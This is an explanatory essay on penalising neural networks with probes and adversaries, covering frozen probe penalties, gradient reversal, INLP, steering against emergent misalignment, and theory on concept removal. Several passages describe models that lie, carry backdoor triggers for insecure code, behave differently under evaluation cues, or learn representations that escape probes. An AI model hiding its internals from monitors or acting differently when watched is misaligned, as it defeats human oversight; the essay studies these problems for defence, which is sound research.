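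Raising λ did not clearly help. With ten probes, toxicity ranged from 0.32 to 0.42 across weights of 1, 10, 100 and 1,000 and three ways of combining the probes. Only the method that used the probes in turn did somewhat better at the two highest weights (0.32 and 0.34, against 0.37 and 0.36). The fading gradient does not explain this well, because at λ = 1,000 the gradient at a logit of 6 is still about 2.5w, ten times the most that λ = 1 can produce.

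Wehner and Fritz believe that fine-tuning lowered all the probe's scores and left their order mostly intact. This would be another case of the uniform shift, and would explain why the training probe's AUC fell only from 0.974 to 0.942. The penalty may also have been weaker because they fitted the probes to activations from Gemma's own replies but applied the penalty to activations from the comments Gemma was learning to imitate. The penalty did little harm to what Gemma learned. Perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, was 33.4 on toxic comments with one probe and 33.3 without the penalty.

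The DPO results look much better, but they don't show that labelling beats a penalty, because the fine-tuning runs taught Gemma to imitate toxic text, while the DPO runs taught it to choose the milder of its own replies. By the same calculation as before, the drop from 0.23 to 0.11 with the text classifier is 2.3 standard errors. The drops to 0.14 and 0.15 with probes are about 1.5 standard errors, and the gap between the classifier and the probes could easily be chance.

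Wehner and Fritz were surprised by how well probes still worked after training. Retrained probes reached 0.926 and 0.992 after DPO with probe labels, but only 0.770 after DPO with classifier labels. They suggest that a model must distinguish chosen replies from rejected ones to learn from the pairs. In their account, when a probe labels the pairs, the features it reads help the model do this, so training favors preserving those features, whereas classifier labels don't create the same pressure.

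This hypothesis is fairly weak, because under DPO a probe can influence the model only through which replies it picks. Another possible explanation is that the classifier-trained model wrote the fewest toxic replies, and those that remained may have been borderline cases that any probe would struggle with. If the AUCs come from about 100 replies, the 0.770 also rests on only about 11 toxic ones and has a standard error of nearly 0.09. Wehner and Fritz add that they cannot tell whether DPO with probe labels removed the toxic processing or left it in place while making the replies politer.

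### Training a model to lie detectably

The same gradient can make a property easier to read. *Inverting the Most Forbidden Technique*, a forum post about a small experiment, describes an attempt to do this for lies. Its author fitted a linear probe to Llama 3.1 8B on role-playing scenarios that gave the model a reason to lie, then froze the probe and fine-tuned the model to reduce the probe's classification error. The loss included a KL term to preserve the model's other abilities. In earlier runs without that term, the model soon stopped producing coherent text.

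With y = 1 for a lie and y = 0 for an honest answer, the gradient of the usual classification loss with respect to h is (p − y)w. Training therefore moves the activations for lies along w and those for honest answers against it. Shifting all activations equally can reduce a penalty on the score alone, but it doesn't help here, because a shift that lowers the loss for one group raises it for the other.

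The probe became better at detecting lies in role-playing scenarios that neither it nor the model had trained on. But it became worse at detecting other kinds of deception, such as when a model told to be dishonest answers factual questions falsely. On a scenario about insider trading, the probe had not been useful even before the fine-tuning. Limiting how much the fine-tuning could change the model helped, but the probe's performance on the other kinds of deception never fully recovered.

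The author put the odds at 5 to 1 that the model had learned to amplify something that merely accompanies lying in those scenarios, rather than a real aspect of deception that is rare elsewhere. The experiment covers one model and one training dataset, so it provides little evidence of how often this would happen.

### Editing activations instead of penalising them

If the task loss has a gradient that moves h along w, a penalty adds an opposing gradient but doesn't remove the original one. Developers can instead edit h during training so that the task loss no longer has this gradient, and turn the edit off after training.

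Concept ablation fine-tuning (CAFT), introduced by Casademunt and colleagues in 2025, deletes an unwanted direction v from the activations while the network trains, using the same projection step as INLP. The later layers receive activations with no component along v, so they cannot learn to use it. The gradient passed back through the projection has no component along v either, so the task loss does not push the earlier layers to change h along v.

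Preventative steering, which Chen and colleagues proposed the same year, adds the unwanted direction instead:

h′ = h + αe

Here e is a persona vector, for instance the average activation when a prompt tells the model to be evil minus the average when a prompt tells it to be helpful. Suppose that fitting the data requires h to move 5 units along e. Lambert explains that if the edit supplies those 5 units, the model does not have to shift in that direction itself. When the developer removes the edit, h returns to where it started. If α is too large, the weights have to move the other way to compensate.

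Researchers have mostly tested these methods on emergent misalignment, in which a model fine-tuned on a narrow set of bad examples, such as harmful medical advice, starts giving harmful answers to unrelated questions. *In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models* (Kaczér, Jørgenvåg et al., 2025) fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B on four such datasets. Steering with an evil persona vector cut misaligned answers to unrelated questions by 96.6% on average. On the bad legal advice dataset, the rate fell from 25.3% to 1.0%. A penalty on the squared distance between the new and original activations, covering every direction, had almost no effect (26.8% on the same dataset).

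However, steering also made the model learn less of what the data taught, so its rate of bad answers to the legal questions themselves fell from 22.7% to 3.9%. In reinforcement learning on school mathematics, a smaller Qwen model improved from 66.3% to 90.7% without steering, but ended at 66.0% with α = 1 and 38.3% with α = 5.

Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher who worked on CAFT, says only that the method "seems to somewhat work". In *It Is Reasonable To Research How To Use Model Internals In Training*, he gives a reason to expect such methods to work best when they steer what a model generalises from its data. Gradient descent tends to take the easiest route to a low loss, so an intervention has to be very robust if the model can only do the task by defeating it, but if the model can do the task in another, acceptable way, the intervention only has to make the bad way harder than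 the good one.

That would help explain why Wehner and Fritz's fine-tuning penalty achieved so little, since a model cannot imitate toxic comments without producing toxic text. It also suggests that a fixed penalty could work on tasks that do not require the unwanted trait.

In *Subliminal Learning as Trait-Direction Drift*, Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026) trained models on number sequences written by another model with a hidden trait, such as a fondness for owls. The trained model can pick up the trait even though the numbers contain no reference to it. Their penalty used a fixed linear score, computed from the model's probabilities for a set of test answers, not from its activations. The penalty was zero while the score stayed within a narrow band around its starting value, and grew with the square of the distance outside it. In Qwen2.5-7B, the share of answers naming owls was 1.1% before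 training, 30.7% after ordinary training and 1.7% after training with the penalty. When the hidden trait was malice, the penalty cut misaligned answers from 29.5% to 6.4%. Accuracy on the number task barely changed.

Ustaomeroglu and Qu (2026), in *BLOCK-EM*, did something similar with activations. They used a sparse autoencoder to find 20 features at layer 20 of Llama-3.1-8B that could both cause misalignment when strengthened and reduce it when weakened. They then fine-tuned the model on bad financial advice with a penalty for each feature that moved in the harmful direction. For a feature that rises with misalignment, the penalty was

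max(0, f − f₀)²

where f is the feature's value in the model during training and f₀ is its value in the original model on the same text. Each feature is a fixed readout of h, much like a frozen probe. The choice of features mattered, because penalising random ones did not help, and picking those that had merely changed the most during fine-tuning helped only partly.

Without the penalty, 40% of answers to unrelated questions were misaligned. A moderate penalty cut this to 21%. A very strong one cut it to 2.8%, but 12% of answers were then incoherent. Across six kinds of bad advice, one intermediate setting reduced misalignment by 93% and lowered performance on the training task by about 4%. In Ustaomeroglu and Qu's own comparison, this trade-off was better than that of preventative steering.

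Those results come from a single pass through the training data. When Ustaomeroglu and Qu trained for longer, misalignment gradually returned, even under strong penalties. It also returned when they froze the layers above layer 20, which the penalty's gradient does not reach, so its return did not depend on those layers learning to work around the penalty. When they replaced the trained model's layer-20 activations with the original model's during generation, the misalignment disappeared, so the harmful signal was already present at layer 20.

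The misalignment had moved to directions that the penalty did not cover, as in the two-coordinate example. A new search of the same layer found more features that could steer the model towards misalignment. Penalising these along with the original 20 kept misalignment lower in long training runs.

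## Training the network against a probe that keeps learning

An adversary, unlike a frozen probe, trains alongside the network. When the network moves a property to another part of h, the adversary can learn to read it there.

Call the layers that compute h the encoder. The adversary minimises L_adv, its loss for predicting the property from h. The encoder and the task layers minimise

L_task − λ · L_adv

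so the encoder gains whenever the adversary predicts badly. Training looks for a saddle point, where neither side can improve its own objective by changing only its own weights. If the task doesn't need the property and the adversary is always fully trained, the encoder's best option is to leave the adversary guessing.

### The gradient reversal layer

Standard training software minimises a single loss over all the weights, but here the adversary has to lower L_adv while the encoder raises it. Ganin and Lempitsky solved this by putting a gradient reversal layer, R, between the encoder and the adversary. R leaves its input unchanged in the forward pass, so R(h) = h, and multiplies the gradient by −λ in the backward pass. The software can then minimise L_task + L_adv as usual. The adversary receives the ordinary gradient and improves, while the encoder receives the flipped gradient and learns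 to make the adversary worse. Without the flip, training would make the property easier to read. Ganin and Lempitsky call R a "pseudo-function" because no real function equals h and also has a slope of −λ.

In the previous section's two-coordinate example, toxic inputs had h = (1, 1), harmless ones had h = (−1, −1), and the probe had w = (2, 0) and b = 0. The gradient of the adversary's loss with respect to h is (p − y)w, which is (−0.24, 0) for a toxic input and (0.24, 0) for a harmless one. With λ = 0.5, the layer passes back (0.12, 0) and (−0.12, 0). Training steps go against the gradient, so the first coordinate falls for toxic inputs and rises for harmless ones, moving the two groups towards each other. The frozen penalty pushed both groups the same way. Against a learning adversary, a uniform shift brings no lasting gain. If the encoder subtracts 4 from every first coordinate, the adversary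 only has to raise b from 0 to 8 to get its old scores back.

λ sets how much task performance the encoder gives up to hinder the adversary. At λ = 0 the adversary is an ordinary probe with no influence on the network. In *Domain-Adversarial Training of Neural Networks* (2015), the layer multiplies by −1 and λ weights the adversary's loss instead. The encoder's gradient is the same, but under plain gradient descent a small λ now slows the adversary too.

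Ganin and Lempitsky used the layer to adapt an image classifier from one domain, or source of images, to another. The adversary needs no task labels, so the images from the new domain can be unlabelled. They justified the method with a known result that the error on the new domain is at most the sum of the error on the old one, a term for how well a classifier can tell the two domains' activations apart, and a constant. Researchers still use the layer this way. *Investigation of generalization to unseen audio generation models* (2026) applies it to a model that scores how well generated audio matches a text description, so that the scores generalize to audio generators missing from the training data.

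In domain adaptation, leftover domain information does no harm as long as accuracy on the new domain improves. But *Vectors Are Not Neutral* (2026) recounts how adversarial training spread to fairness and privacy, where the adversary predicts something like race or gender. Training there is meant to remove that information, so whatever remains is a problem.

### Race, gender and age in tweets

Elazar and Goldberg (2018), in *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data*, measured how much information is left. Their encoder was an LSTM, a network that reads a text word by word and updates a running summary, and h was the final summary. A small classifier used h to predict either a tweet's sentiment (labeled by the emojis it had contained) or whether the tweet had mentioned another user. An adversary of the same design tried to predict the author's race, gender or age. The race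 labels were a proxy, based on an automatic method that used the author's location and words to sort tweets into African-American and Standard American English. Each label had two equally common values, so chance accuracy was 50%.

The adversary's accuracy soon fell to about chance and stayed there. On the sentiment task, it was 49.0% after 50 passes through the data. Elazar and Goldberg then froze the encoder and trained a new classifier on its activations, using the same architecture and tweets as the adversary. The new classifier predicted race with 56.0% accuracy, and with 59.7% accuracy on tweets not used in the adversarial training. The 56.0% figure comes from 10,000 tweets and has a standard error of half a point, so the seven-point gap between it and the adversary's accuracy is not noise.

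All figures in this table are accuracies in percent:

| Task and attribute | Network trained to predict the attribute | New classifier, no adversary | New classifier, after adversary | Task, no adversary | Task, with adversary |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment, race | 83.9 | 64.5 | 56.0 | 67.4 | 64.7 |
| Mention, race | 83.9 | 71.5 | 63.1 | 81.2 | 81.5 |
| Mention, gender | 67.7 | 60.1 | 58.5 | 77.5 | 75.6 |
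| Mention, age | 64.8 | 59.4 | 57.3 | 74.7 | 72.5 |

Adversarial training removed 59% of the leakage (the new classifier's accuracy above chance) in the first row, but only 39%, 16% and 22% in the other three.

Elazar and Goldberg tried to strengthen the adversary. Enlarging its hidden layer from 300 units didn't help with race on the sentiment task, but 8,000 units lowered the new classifier's accuracy to 55.4% for gender, and 500 units lowered it to 54.3% for age. When they raised λ from 1 to 5, the new classifier's accuracy was 53.2% for age, and task accuracy fell by another 3.5 points. The same λ stopped the network from learning sentiment at all. With five adversaries that had different starting weights, the new classifier's accuracy was 54.8% for race, 54.1% for gender and 55.7% for age, but with ten the network could not learn its main task.

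No setting was best everywhere, and combining settings didn't help. Some of these gains may be luck, since they come from the best of many settings, and the drop from 56.0% to 54.8% for race is less than two standard errors. When race was correlated with sentiment in the training data, larger adversaries and higher λ increased leakage.

### Why an adversary at chance proves little

Neither capacity nor overfitting explains this gap. The new classifier had the same architecture as the adversary, and new classifiers trained on 90% of the adversary's own training tweets still scored between 58.1% and 64.3% on the other 10%. The main remaining difference is that the new classifier fits fixed activations, while the adversary fits activations that the encoder keeps changing.

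A one-dimensional example shows how misleading this can be. Suppose the representation h is a for toxic inputs and −a for harmless ones, and the adversary's logit is w·h. While a and w are both positive, the adversary classifies every input correctly, and the reversed gradient pushes a down. Once a drops below zero, the adversary misclassifies every input, so its own gradient pushes w down. When w also becomes negative, the adversary is correct again, and the reversed gradient pushes a back up.

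Both a and w oscillate around zero. If the swings are small, the adversary's accuracy averages about 50%. Yet a is almost never zero, so a new probe fitted at nearly any moment would separate the groups perfectly. With λ = 1 and steps of finite size, each simultaneous update makes a² + w² slightly larger, so the swings grow. Real networks are far more complicated, but the adversary's accuracy in Elazar and Goldberg's runs also fluctuated around chance.

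Changes to the encoder during training can be enough to make a probe fail, even when the information survives. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) reports that probes fitted to a model fell to near chance within 1,500 further training steps. An affine map (a matrix multiplication plus an offset) between the old and new activations restored the probes in all nine cases, and fitting the map required no labels.

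Ganin and Lempitsky had already noted that the adversary's loss measures how similar the two groups' activations are only if the adversary is optimal. In *TEMPER*, Öztürk, Krivokuća Hahn and colleagues (2026) point out that a classifier that beats chance on new data shows that h contains the property, but one at chance doesn't show that the property is gone, because another classifier might find it. They were removing gender from the embeddings (activations used as stored templates) of a face recognition network. In one variant of their method, the adversary never got above 51.8%, while a classifier trained afterwards reached at least 62.2%. The adversary received a noisy copy of the activations and the later classifier received a clean one, so the changing encoder was not the only cause of the gap.

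Elazar and Goldberg tried resetting the adversary every few epochs and giving it a head start, but neither helped. This suggests that stale weights are not the whole explanation, though a reset adversary still has to learn from an encoder that keeps changing. Elazar and Goldberg also found rarer words in the tweets whose race label new classifiers consistently predicted correctly. These words may get too few training updates for the encoder to learn to hide what they reveal.

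### Attempts to stabilise the training

The reversed gradient also has the wrong magnitude. Like the frozen penalty on p, it fades when the probe is confidently right, so the encoder gets almost no correction when the property is easiest to read. When the probe is confidently wrong, the factor |p − y| is close to 1, and the gradient strongly pushes the encoder to make the probe even more wrong, which swaps the groups instead of merging them.

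*Latent Instruction Representation Alignment* (2026) describes a defence for language models against jailbreaks and backdoors. Gradient reversal worked less well there than training in alternating phases, where each round trains the classifier first and then trains the model against it. The paper suggests the small gradients as a reason for the difference.

Öztürk and colleagues addressed the overshoot by rewarding the encoder for making the adversary uncertain. Uncertainty is greatest at a 50–50 prediction, so the encoder gains nothing by swapping the groups. They also gave the adversary three steps for each encoder step and kept showing it activations from earlier in training, to stop the encoder from returning to directions the adversary had forgotten. When gender could be predicted with at most 52.5% accuracy, close to chance, their system still matched 82.4% of same-person pairs, compared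 with 76.7% for the best earlier method.

In their own tests, most of this improvement came from two other parts of the method, a good starting point and a term that preserves the similarity between images of the same person. Where gender accuracy was between 54.6% and 91.0%, keeping fewer dimensions without using gender labels beat an earlier method that used an ensemble of adversaries. Any claim that an adversary removed a property needs this kind of control.

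LEACE has no adversary, so it avoids the instability. In the same face data, it reduced a linear classifier's accuracy on gender to 48.0%, but a nonlinear classifier still reached 96.0%, compared with 95.8% before the edit.

*BLIND* (Orgad and Belinkov, 2022) keeps the second classifier but doesn't reverse its gradient. In one version, the classifier predicts the protected attribute from h, and the method multiplies each example's task loss by (1 − p)^γ, where p is the probability the classifier gives to the correct attribute. With γ = 2, the loss is multiplied by 0.01 when p = 0.9 and by 0.25 when p = 0.5, so the network learns mostly from examples that reveal little about the attribute. The method aims to reduce biased predictions, not to make the attribute unreadable. With BERT on tweets from the same source as Elazar and Goldberg's, the typical gap in true positive rate between the two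 racial groups fell from 0.267 to 0.124, and accuracy fell from 77.9% to 76.2%. The gender gap in predicting occupations from biographies shrank much less, from 0.136 to 0.122, and accuracy fell by three points.

As of 2026, adversarial training still tends to remove attributes only partially. *Age Predictors Through the Lens of Generalization, Bias Mitigation, and Interpretability* (2026) reports that new classifiers recovered the targeted attributes after adversarial training, though less accurately than without it. Possible reasons include too small an adversary and correlation between the attributes and the prediction target.

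Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *When Evaluation Becomes a Side Channel*, applied gradient reversal to language models that behave differently when certain cues are present, as a model might if it could tell an evaluation from real use. The adversary tried to read the cue from h. Some models agreed with a user's false scientific claims depending on the user's persona, and others wrote insecure code after a trigger. The training could suppress these behaviours without a measurable loss in usefulness. In the agreeable models, the behaviour and the probe's accuracy collapsed together at a moderate penalty weight. In the insecure-code models, the behaviour disappeared while a probe could still read the trigger. In some runs on a second model family, the behaviour vanished and then came back as the weight increased. Because raising the weight gradually can itself affect the outcome, Santos-Grueiro did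 this only to locate the transitions, then retrained from scratch at fixed weights to confirm them.

### The argument over refreshing probes

A developer who wants to change a model's behaviour faces a tradeoff between frozen and updated probes. After training against a frozen probe, a retrained one can usually still read the property, as in the fine-tuning runs of Wehner and Fritz. If the probe is updated during training, the network can no longer lower the penalty simply by moving h along one direction. It has to change what it does or make the property hard to read for every probe of that kind.

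This is why Nanda, in *It Is Reasonable To Research How To Use Model Internals In Training*, is more concerned about probes that developers regularly retrain, say every 100 steps, than about frozen ones. He expects retraining to make the method work better, but also to make the model's representations hard to probe, which might break other interpretability tools too.

A commenter objected that Nanda had given no clear argument for this. Adding a probe to the loss can have three outcomes: the model improves, it moves the property to where a new probe can find it, or it moves the property beyond the reach of such probes. If the second has happened, a model that has made one linear shift will probably make another, so refreshing the probe looks like the same bet, and someone who accepted it the first time should accept it again. Nanda answered that continued refreshing will eventually destroy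 the ability to probe, because it puts far more pressure on "the property of being probeable".

Nanda's conclusion can hold even if the commenter is right about each individual refresh. If every refresh had an independent 2% chance of ending in the third outcome, the chance of it happening at least once in fifty refreshes would be 64%. But the pressure eases once the model's behaviour improves, so a lot depends on which change happens first in training. The commenter suggested that constantly updating the probe might help, since shifting the representation would stop working.

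In *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability*, the researchers trained the probes further after each of the model's training steps, using the model's current activations on a fixed set of labelled texts. The linear probe's direction turned by up to about 90 degrees over the run. Qwen3-14B's honesty score, on a test of whether a model contradicts its stated beliefs under pressure, rose from 0.47 to 0.63 with one linear probe per layer and to 0.75 with several. New linear probes could still detect dishonesty with an AUC of at least 0.98, compared with 0.99 before training. For harmfulness, the AUCs after training against one linear probe were 0.87 on Mistral and 0.90 on Llama, each within 0.01 of the original model's. Fitting the probes from scratch after every step gave similar results, except that some later layers became harder to probe.

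So refreshing a probe doesn't quickly make a property unreadable. But these runs lasted only 30 to 50 steps, with a KL penalty holding the model near its starting point, and Nanda's prediction is about what happens eventually.

The setup also put less pressure on the model to hide information from probes than adversarial removal does. Elazar and Goldberg's encoder received fixed tweets, so it could hide race only by representing the same tweets differently. A language model that writes its own answers can lower the probe's score by writing different ones. The penalty here pushed the scores of those answers towards the harmless or honest side, not towards chance. It did not directly train the model to represent harmful and harmless texts alike, and the new probes' AUCs measure whether the model still represents such texts differently.

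Training changed the models' answers, but often not in the way a developer would want. Models trained against harmfulness probes explicitly refused harmful requests in at most 1% of responses. Llama answered a request for bomb-making instructions with a recipe for chicken fajitas, and many other responses, especially from Mistral, were garbled.

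## How correlated features make a penalty remove the wrong thing

Suppose most of the toxic replies in a probe's fitting data are about politics. The probe may then partly respond to politics, and a penalty on its score will push the network away from political subjects as well as from insults. Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022), in *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection*, argue that this happens even under conditions that should favour the probe. Their argument covers both deletion with INLP and training against an adversary.

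Kumar and colleagues call a feature (one entry of h) concept-causal if changing the concept in the input changes the feature. If the concept is gender, for example, one could rewrite a biography to describe a man instead of a woman and see which entries of h change. All other features count as task features. Ideally, a removal method deletes every concept-causal feature and keeps every task feature intact. Kumar and colleagues can accept a method that leaves some concept-causal features behind, but not one that damages task features.

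### Why a good probe reads the wrong feature

If task features improve a probe's accuracy, the probe will obviously use them. Kumar and colleagues prove a lemma for the case where they don't improve it. The lemma makes four assumptions:

- The activations come from a frozen network, and each entry is either a concept-causal feature or a task feature, never a mixture.
- A linear probe that reads only the concept-causal features can classify every training example correctly.
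- Training finds the maximum-margin probe, whose boundary is as far as possible from the nearest example. The activations are centred, so the boundary passes through zero.
- Take the best probe that reads only concept-causal features, and look at the examples nearest its boundary. Some linear function of the task features also separates these examples by concept label.

Under these assumptions, the maximum-margin probe always gives some weight to the task features. The result also applies to ordinary probes because logistic regression, trained for long enough on separable data, converges to the maximum-margin direction.

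The last assumption is weaker than it looks because it concerns only the few examples nearest the boundary. Correlation makes it more likely to hold. For example, if most men in the data are engineers, the men whose gender is hardest to classify will probably be engineers too.

Kumar and colleagues illustrate the problem with a network that predicts people's professions, where gender is the concept to remove and each is a single number. The values below are invented:

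| Group | Share of data | Profession feature, m | Gender feature, g |
|---|---|---|---|
| Male engineers | 40% | 1 | 1 |
| Female teachers | 40% | −1 | −1 |
| Male teachers | 10% | −2 | 2 |
| Female engineers | 10% | 2 | −2 |

A gender probe with w = (0, 1) uses only g. It classifies everyone correctly, and the people nearest its boundary are at distance 1. If we turn w by an angle θ towards the profession feature, it becomes (sin θ, cos θ). Male engineers and female teachers are then at distance cos θ + sin θ from the boundary, and the other two groups are at 2 cos θ − 2 sin θ. With θ = 0.1 radians, about 6 degrees, these distances are 1.09 and 1.79. The margin has grown from 1 to 1.09, although accuracy was already perfect.

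The general proof works the same way. Turning the probe's direction by a small angle θ reduces the concept feature's contribution by a fraction of about θ²/2, while the task feature adds an amount proportional to θ. For small enough angles, the examples nearest the boundary therefore always move farther from it. Some of the other examples may move closer, but they stay outside the original margin. In the four-group example, the margin is largest when tan θ = 1/3. The probe's direction is then (1, 3), and all four groups are at distance 1.26 from the boundary.

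If the concept has only one feature, the last assumption is also necessary. The maximum-margin probe doesn't use the task features when they don't separate the nearest examples.

A penalty from a frozen probe has the same tilt. When w points along (1, 3), the penalty pushes on the profession feature a third as hard as on the gender feature.

### How projection makes a fair classifier unfair

Suppose the network's final layer predicts "engineer" whenever m is positive. This classifier is fair in the sense that it ignores g. One round of INLP with the tilted probe changes h to

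h′ = h − [(m + 3g)/10] (1, 3)

so the new profession feature is 0.9m − 0.3g. The classifier still gets all four groups right. But consider two new engineers, both with m = 1: a man with g = 4 and a woman with g = −4. Before the projection, the classifier called both of them engineers. Afterwards their profession features are −0.3 and 2.1, so it calls the man a teacher. The projection that was supposed to remove gender has written gender into the feature that the classifier reads.

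Kumar and colleagues' theorem on INLP generalises this. If the probe gives weight to both concept and task features, the first projection mixes them, and later projections can't separate them because each one irreversibly discards a direction. If the probe uses only task features, which they consider very unlikely, the first projection damages those features and leaves the concept untouched. Each further projection that removes something new shortens the activations, so enough projections can delete everything. In the example, a second projection would put everyone at (0, 0).

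### Why an adversary can miss the concept

The theorem on adversarial removal keeps the frozen, unmixed features and adds a trainable linear layer. A linear task classifier and a linear adversary both read that layer's output. Since the task classifier uses only one direction of the output, the proof treats the output as a single number, s.

In the example, the layer that developers want is s = m, which puts the nearest people at distance 1 from the profession boundary. But the main-task classifier, like the probe, can widen its margin by using a correlated concept. The layer s = (3m + g)/√10 uses gender and puts every group at distance 1.26.

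An adversary that predicts "man" whenever s is positive is right for 80% of people with either layer. Both layers predict profession perfectly, so for every person in the training data, s has the same sign in both. A linear adversary with no offset classifies people using only that sign, so it makes the same predictions with either layer. For the two new engineers, however, the second layer gives s = 2.21 for the man and −0.32 for the woman, and the classifier labels the woman a teacher.

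In general, the theorem states that some encoder still uses the concept, gives the adversary exactly the same accuracy as the correct encoder, and has a wider margin on the main task. But the encoder trains on the adversary's loss, which can differ even when accuracy is the same, so Kumar and colleagues need two more assumptions to show that training favors the wrong encoder. The task and concept labels must agree on the examples nearest the correct task boundary, and the concept features must help the main task on those examples more than they help the adversary on its own hardest examples. Under these conditions, the correct encoder isn't an equilibrium, because tilting it slightly towards the concept improves the combined objective.

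### The accuracy floor

The adversary's 80% accuracy in the example comes from the data. Task and concept labels agree for 80% of people, so a probe that guesses "man" for every engineer and "woman" for every teacher is right 80% of the time without using any concept-causal feature. As long as h allows perfect prediction of profession, removing gender from h can't lower the best probe's accuracy below 80%.

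A penalty that forces the probe's accuracy down to 50% must damage the main task. Suppose no probe can match the gender label for more than half the people. If a probe could copy the profession classifier's output, then that output must also differ from the gender label for at least 50% of people. Gender and profession labels differ for only 20%, so the output must be wrong about profession for at least 30%. Task accuracy can't exceed 70%, and it reaches that level only if all the errors fall on people whose two labels agree. If the error rate is the same whether or not the labels agree, task accuracy is at most 50%, no better than guessing.

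Kumar and colleagues write κ for the share of examples on which the two labels agree. If the labels are balanced and the task label is perfectly decodable, the probe's accuracy is at least κ. Forcing the probe's accuracy down to 50% limits task accuracy to at most 1.5 − κ, which is 90% at κ = 0.6 but only 55% at κ = 0.95.

A developer who sees the adversary's accuracy settle at κ can't conclude that removal worked, because both layers in the example give that result. Testing a new probe on examples where the labels are uncorrelated avoids the floor. Canby and colleagues also trained their checking probes on such examples, citing the risk that Kumar and colleagues describe.

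### Measuring reliance on the concept

Since probe accuracy can't settle the matter, Kumar and colleagues look at the main classifier's mistakes. They call the examples where the labels follow the usual correlation the majority group, and the rest the minority group. A classifier that relies on the concept should do badly on the minority group, where the correlation misleads it. The spuriousness score of a classifier f is

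ψ(f) = |1 − Acc_f(minority) / Acc_clean(minority)|

where the clean classifier comes from training on examples that all have the same concept value, such as tweets by women only. The concept can't help with the main task there.

Suppose the clean classifier is right on 80% of the minority group and f on 60%. Then ψ(f) = |1 − 0.60/0.80| = 0.25. Yet f could still have the higher overall accuracy. If κ = 0.8, and f is right on 95% of the majority group and the clean classifier on 85%, then overall accuracy is 88% for f and 84% for the clean classifier.

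The score doesn't distinguish reliance on a concept from damage to the classifier. A classifier that guesses at random uses no concept, yet its minority accuracy of 50% gives it a score of 0.375.

### Experiments on four datasets

Kumar and colleagues then tested both methods on networks that didn't have to satisfy the theorems' assumptions:

| Dataset | Main task | Concept |
|---|---|---|
| MultiNLI | Whether one sentence contradicts another | Negation words, such as "never", in the second sentence |
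| Twitter-PAN16 | Whether a tweet mentions another user | Author's gender |
| Twitter-AAE | Whether a tweet's sentiment is positive | Author's race, inferred from words and location |
| Synthetic text | Whether a text contains number words | Length of the text |

For the first three datasets, they fine-tuned RoBERTa, a relative of BERT, on samples of 10,000 examples. For the synthetic texts, they summed ready-made word vectors. They varied κ by changing the sizes of the majority and minority groups, and ran every setting with three random seeds.

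The INLP experiments began with clean classifiers, which didn't use the concept, so a sound removal method should have left them unchanged. On MultiNLI, repeated projection instead reduced task accuracy to 50% for every κ above 0.5. Accuracy fell below 60% on the two Twitter datasets. On synthetic text, it fell to 50% at every κ, and faster at higher values. Retraining the task classifier after each projection did not prevent the decline.

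The MultiNLI result is weaker evidence against INLP than it first appears. When κ was 0.5, a probe on the clean network could detect negation only about half the time, so the activations contained almost nothing for INLP to remove. At higher κ, the probe could succeed only by using task features, and INLP deleted those. The result shows the risk of running INLP without checking that the activations encode the concept, but the lemma covers a different case, in which the concept's own features are enough to predict it. The synthetic texts are closer to that case because the task and the concept were each fully predictable from their own features.

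Developers who stop INLP when task accuracy starts to drop may stop too late. On synthetic text with κ = 0.8, accuracy dropped at about the seventh projection. By then, adding or removing the padding words that made a text long changed the classifier's predicted probability by about 25 percentage points, more than before INLP. Because this measurement changes the concept in the input, it distinguishes reliance on the concept from damage caused by INLP. It correlated at 0.83 with the spuriousness score on the same dataset, which gives some reason to trust the score elsewhere.

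The INLP theorem predicts that activations will shrink to zero, but on the real datasets they only got shorter. Kumar and colleagues suggest that the activations also contained features unrelated to the concept label, which INLP would not remove.

For adversarial removal, the whole network was trained against a linear adversary with gradient reversal. The reported results use the most effective of the penalty weights tried, which ranged from 0.00001 to 2. On MultiNLI, the spuriousness score was lower than after ordinary training but still well above zero, and the adversary's accuracy levelled off near κ. On the Twitter datasets, the score hardly changed. On synthetic text, the score was zero after ordinary training and positive after adversarial training. In another run, adversarial training started from a clean classifier, and the score stayed low for six iterations and then rose.

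### Objections to amnesic probing and leakage tests

Kumar and colleagues object that amnesic probing gives the wrong answer for their clean classifiers. These classifiers never used the concept that INLP was meant to remove, but INLP still lowered their accuracy, so a researcher would conclude that they had used it.

The controls that Elazar and colleagues added to amnesic probing don't fully solve this problem. Removing random directions does little harm, so the deleted concept looks important by comparison. Restoring the true concept label can also mislead. Suppose INLP has destroyed a clean profession classifier on data with κ = 0.8. If a developer restores the gender label and retrains the last layer, the layer can predict profession from gender and reach 80% accuracy. Most of the lost accuracy returns, even though the original classifier never used gender.

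Kumar and colleagues also reject Elazar and Goldberg's view that leakage proves adversarial removal has failed, since the main classifier may not use the leaked information. In the profession example, a developer who chose the layer with less leakage would choose the unfair one, which uses gender. That layer gives s = 1.26 for every engineer and −1.26 for every teacher, so no probe can predict gender from s with more than 80% accuracy. The correct layer gives men s = 1 or −2 and women s = −1 or 2, so a nonlinear probe can predict gender perfectly.

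Whether this objection matters depends on the penalty's purpose. If the aim is to stop an outsider from reading someone's race or gender from stored activations, the leakage itself is the harm, and it doesn't matter what the classifier uses.

### Limits of the argument and later replies

The theorems assume a frozen network with unmixed features, linear classifiers and maximum-margin training. The frozen network is the most important limit because a probe penalty is meant to change the network. Kumar and colleagues acknowledge this limit, and they train the encoder in their adversarial experiments. The first part of the adversarial theorem shows that a bad encoder exists, but not that training finds it. They tested two methods and conjecture that any other method built on a probe will fail in similar ways. They did not test a frozen penalty on a language model that writes its own text.

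In a forum thread called *a mystery about high dimensional concept encoding*, INLP's lead author, Ravfogel, recommended the paper for its discussion of "subtle limitations" but said the methods "are effective in practice".

Canby and colleagues object that people have used evidence about linear deletion alone to argue against intervening on activations in general. In their test on BERT's last layer, INLP at its best setting scored 0.33 out of 1 for deleting the subject's number (singular or plural) and 0.78 for preserving a nearby noun's number. AlterRep, which uses the same probes to swap the value, scored 1.00 and 0.72. INLP's main fault here was incomplete deletion rather than damage to the other noun's number. But that setting used few projections, and preservation got worse once the edits were strong enough.

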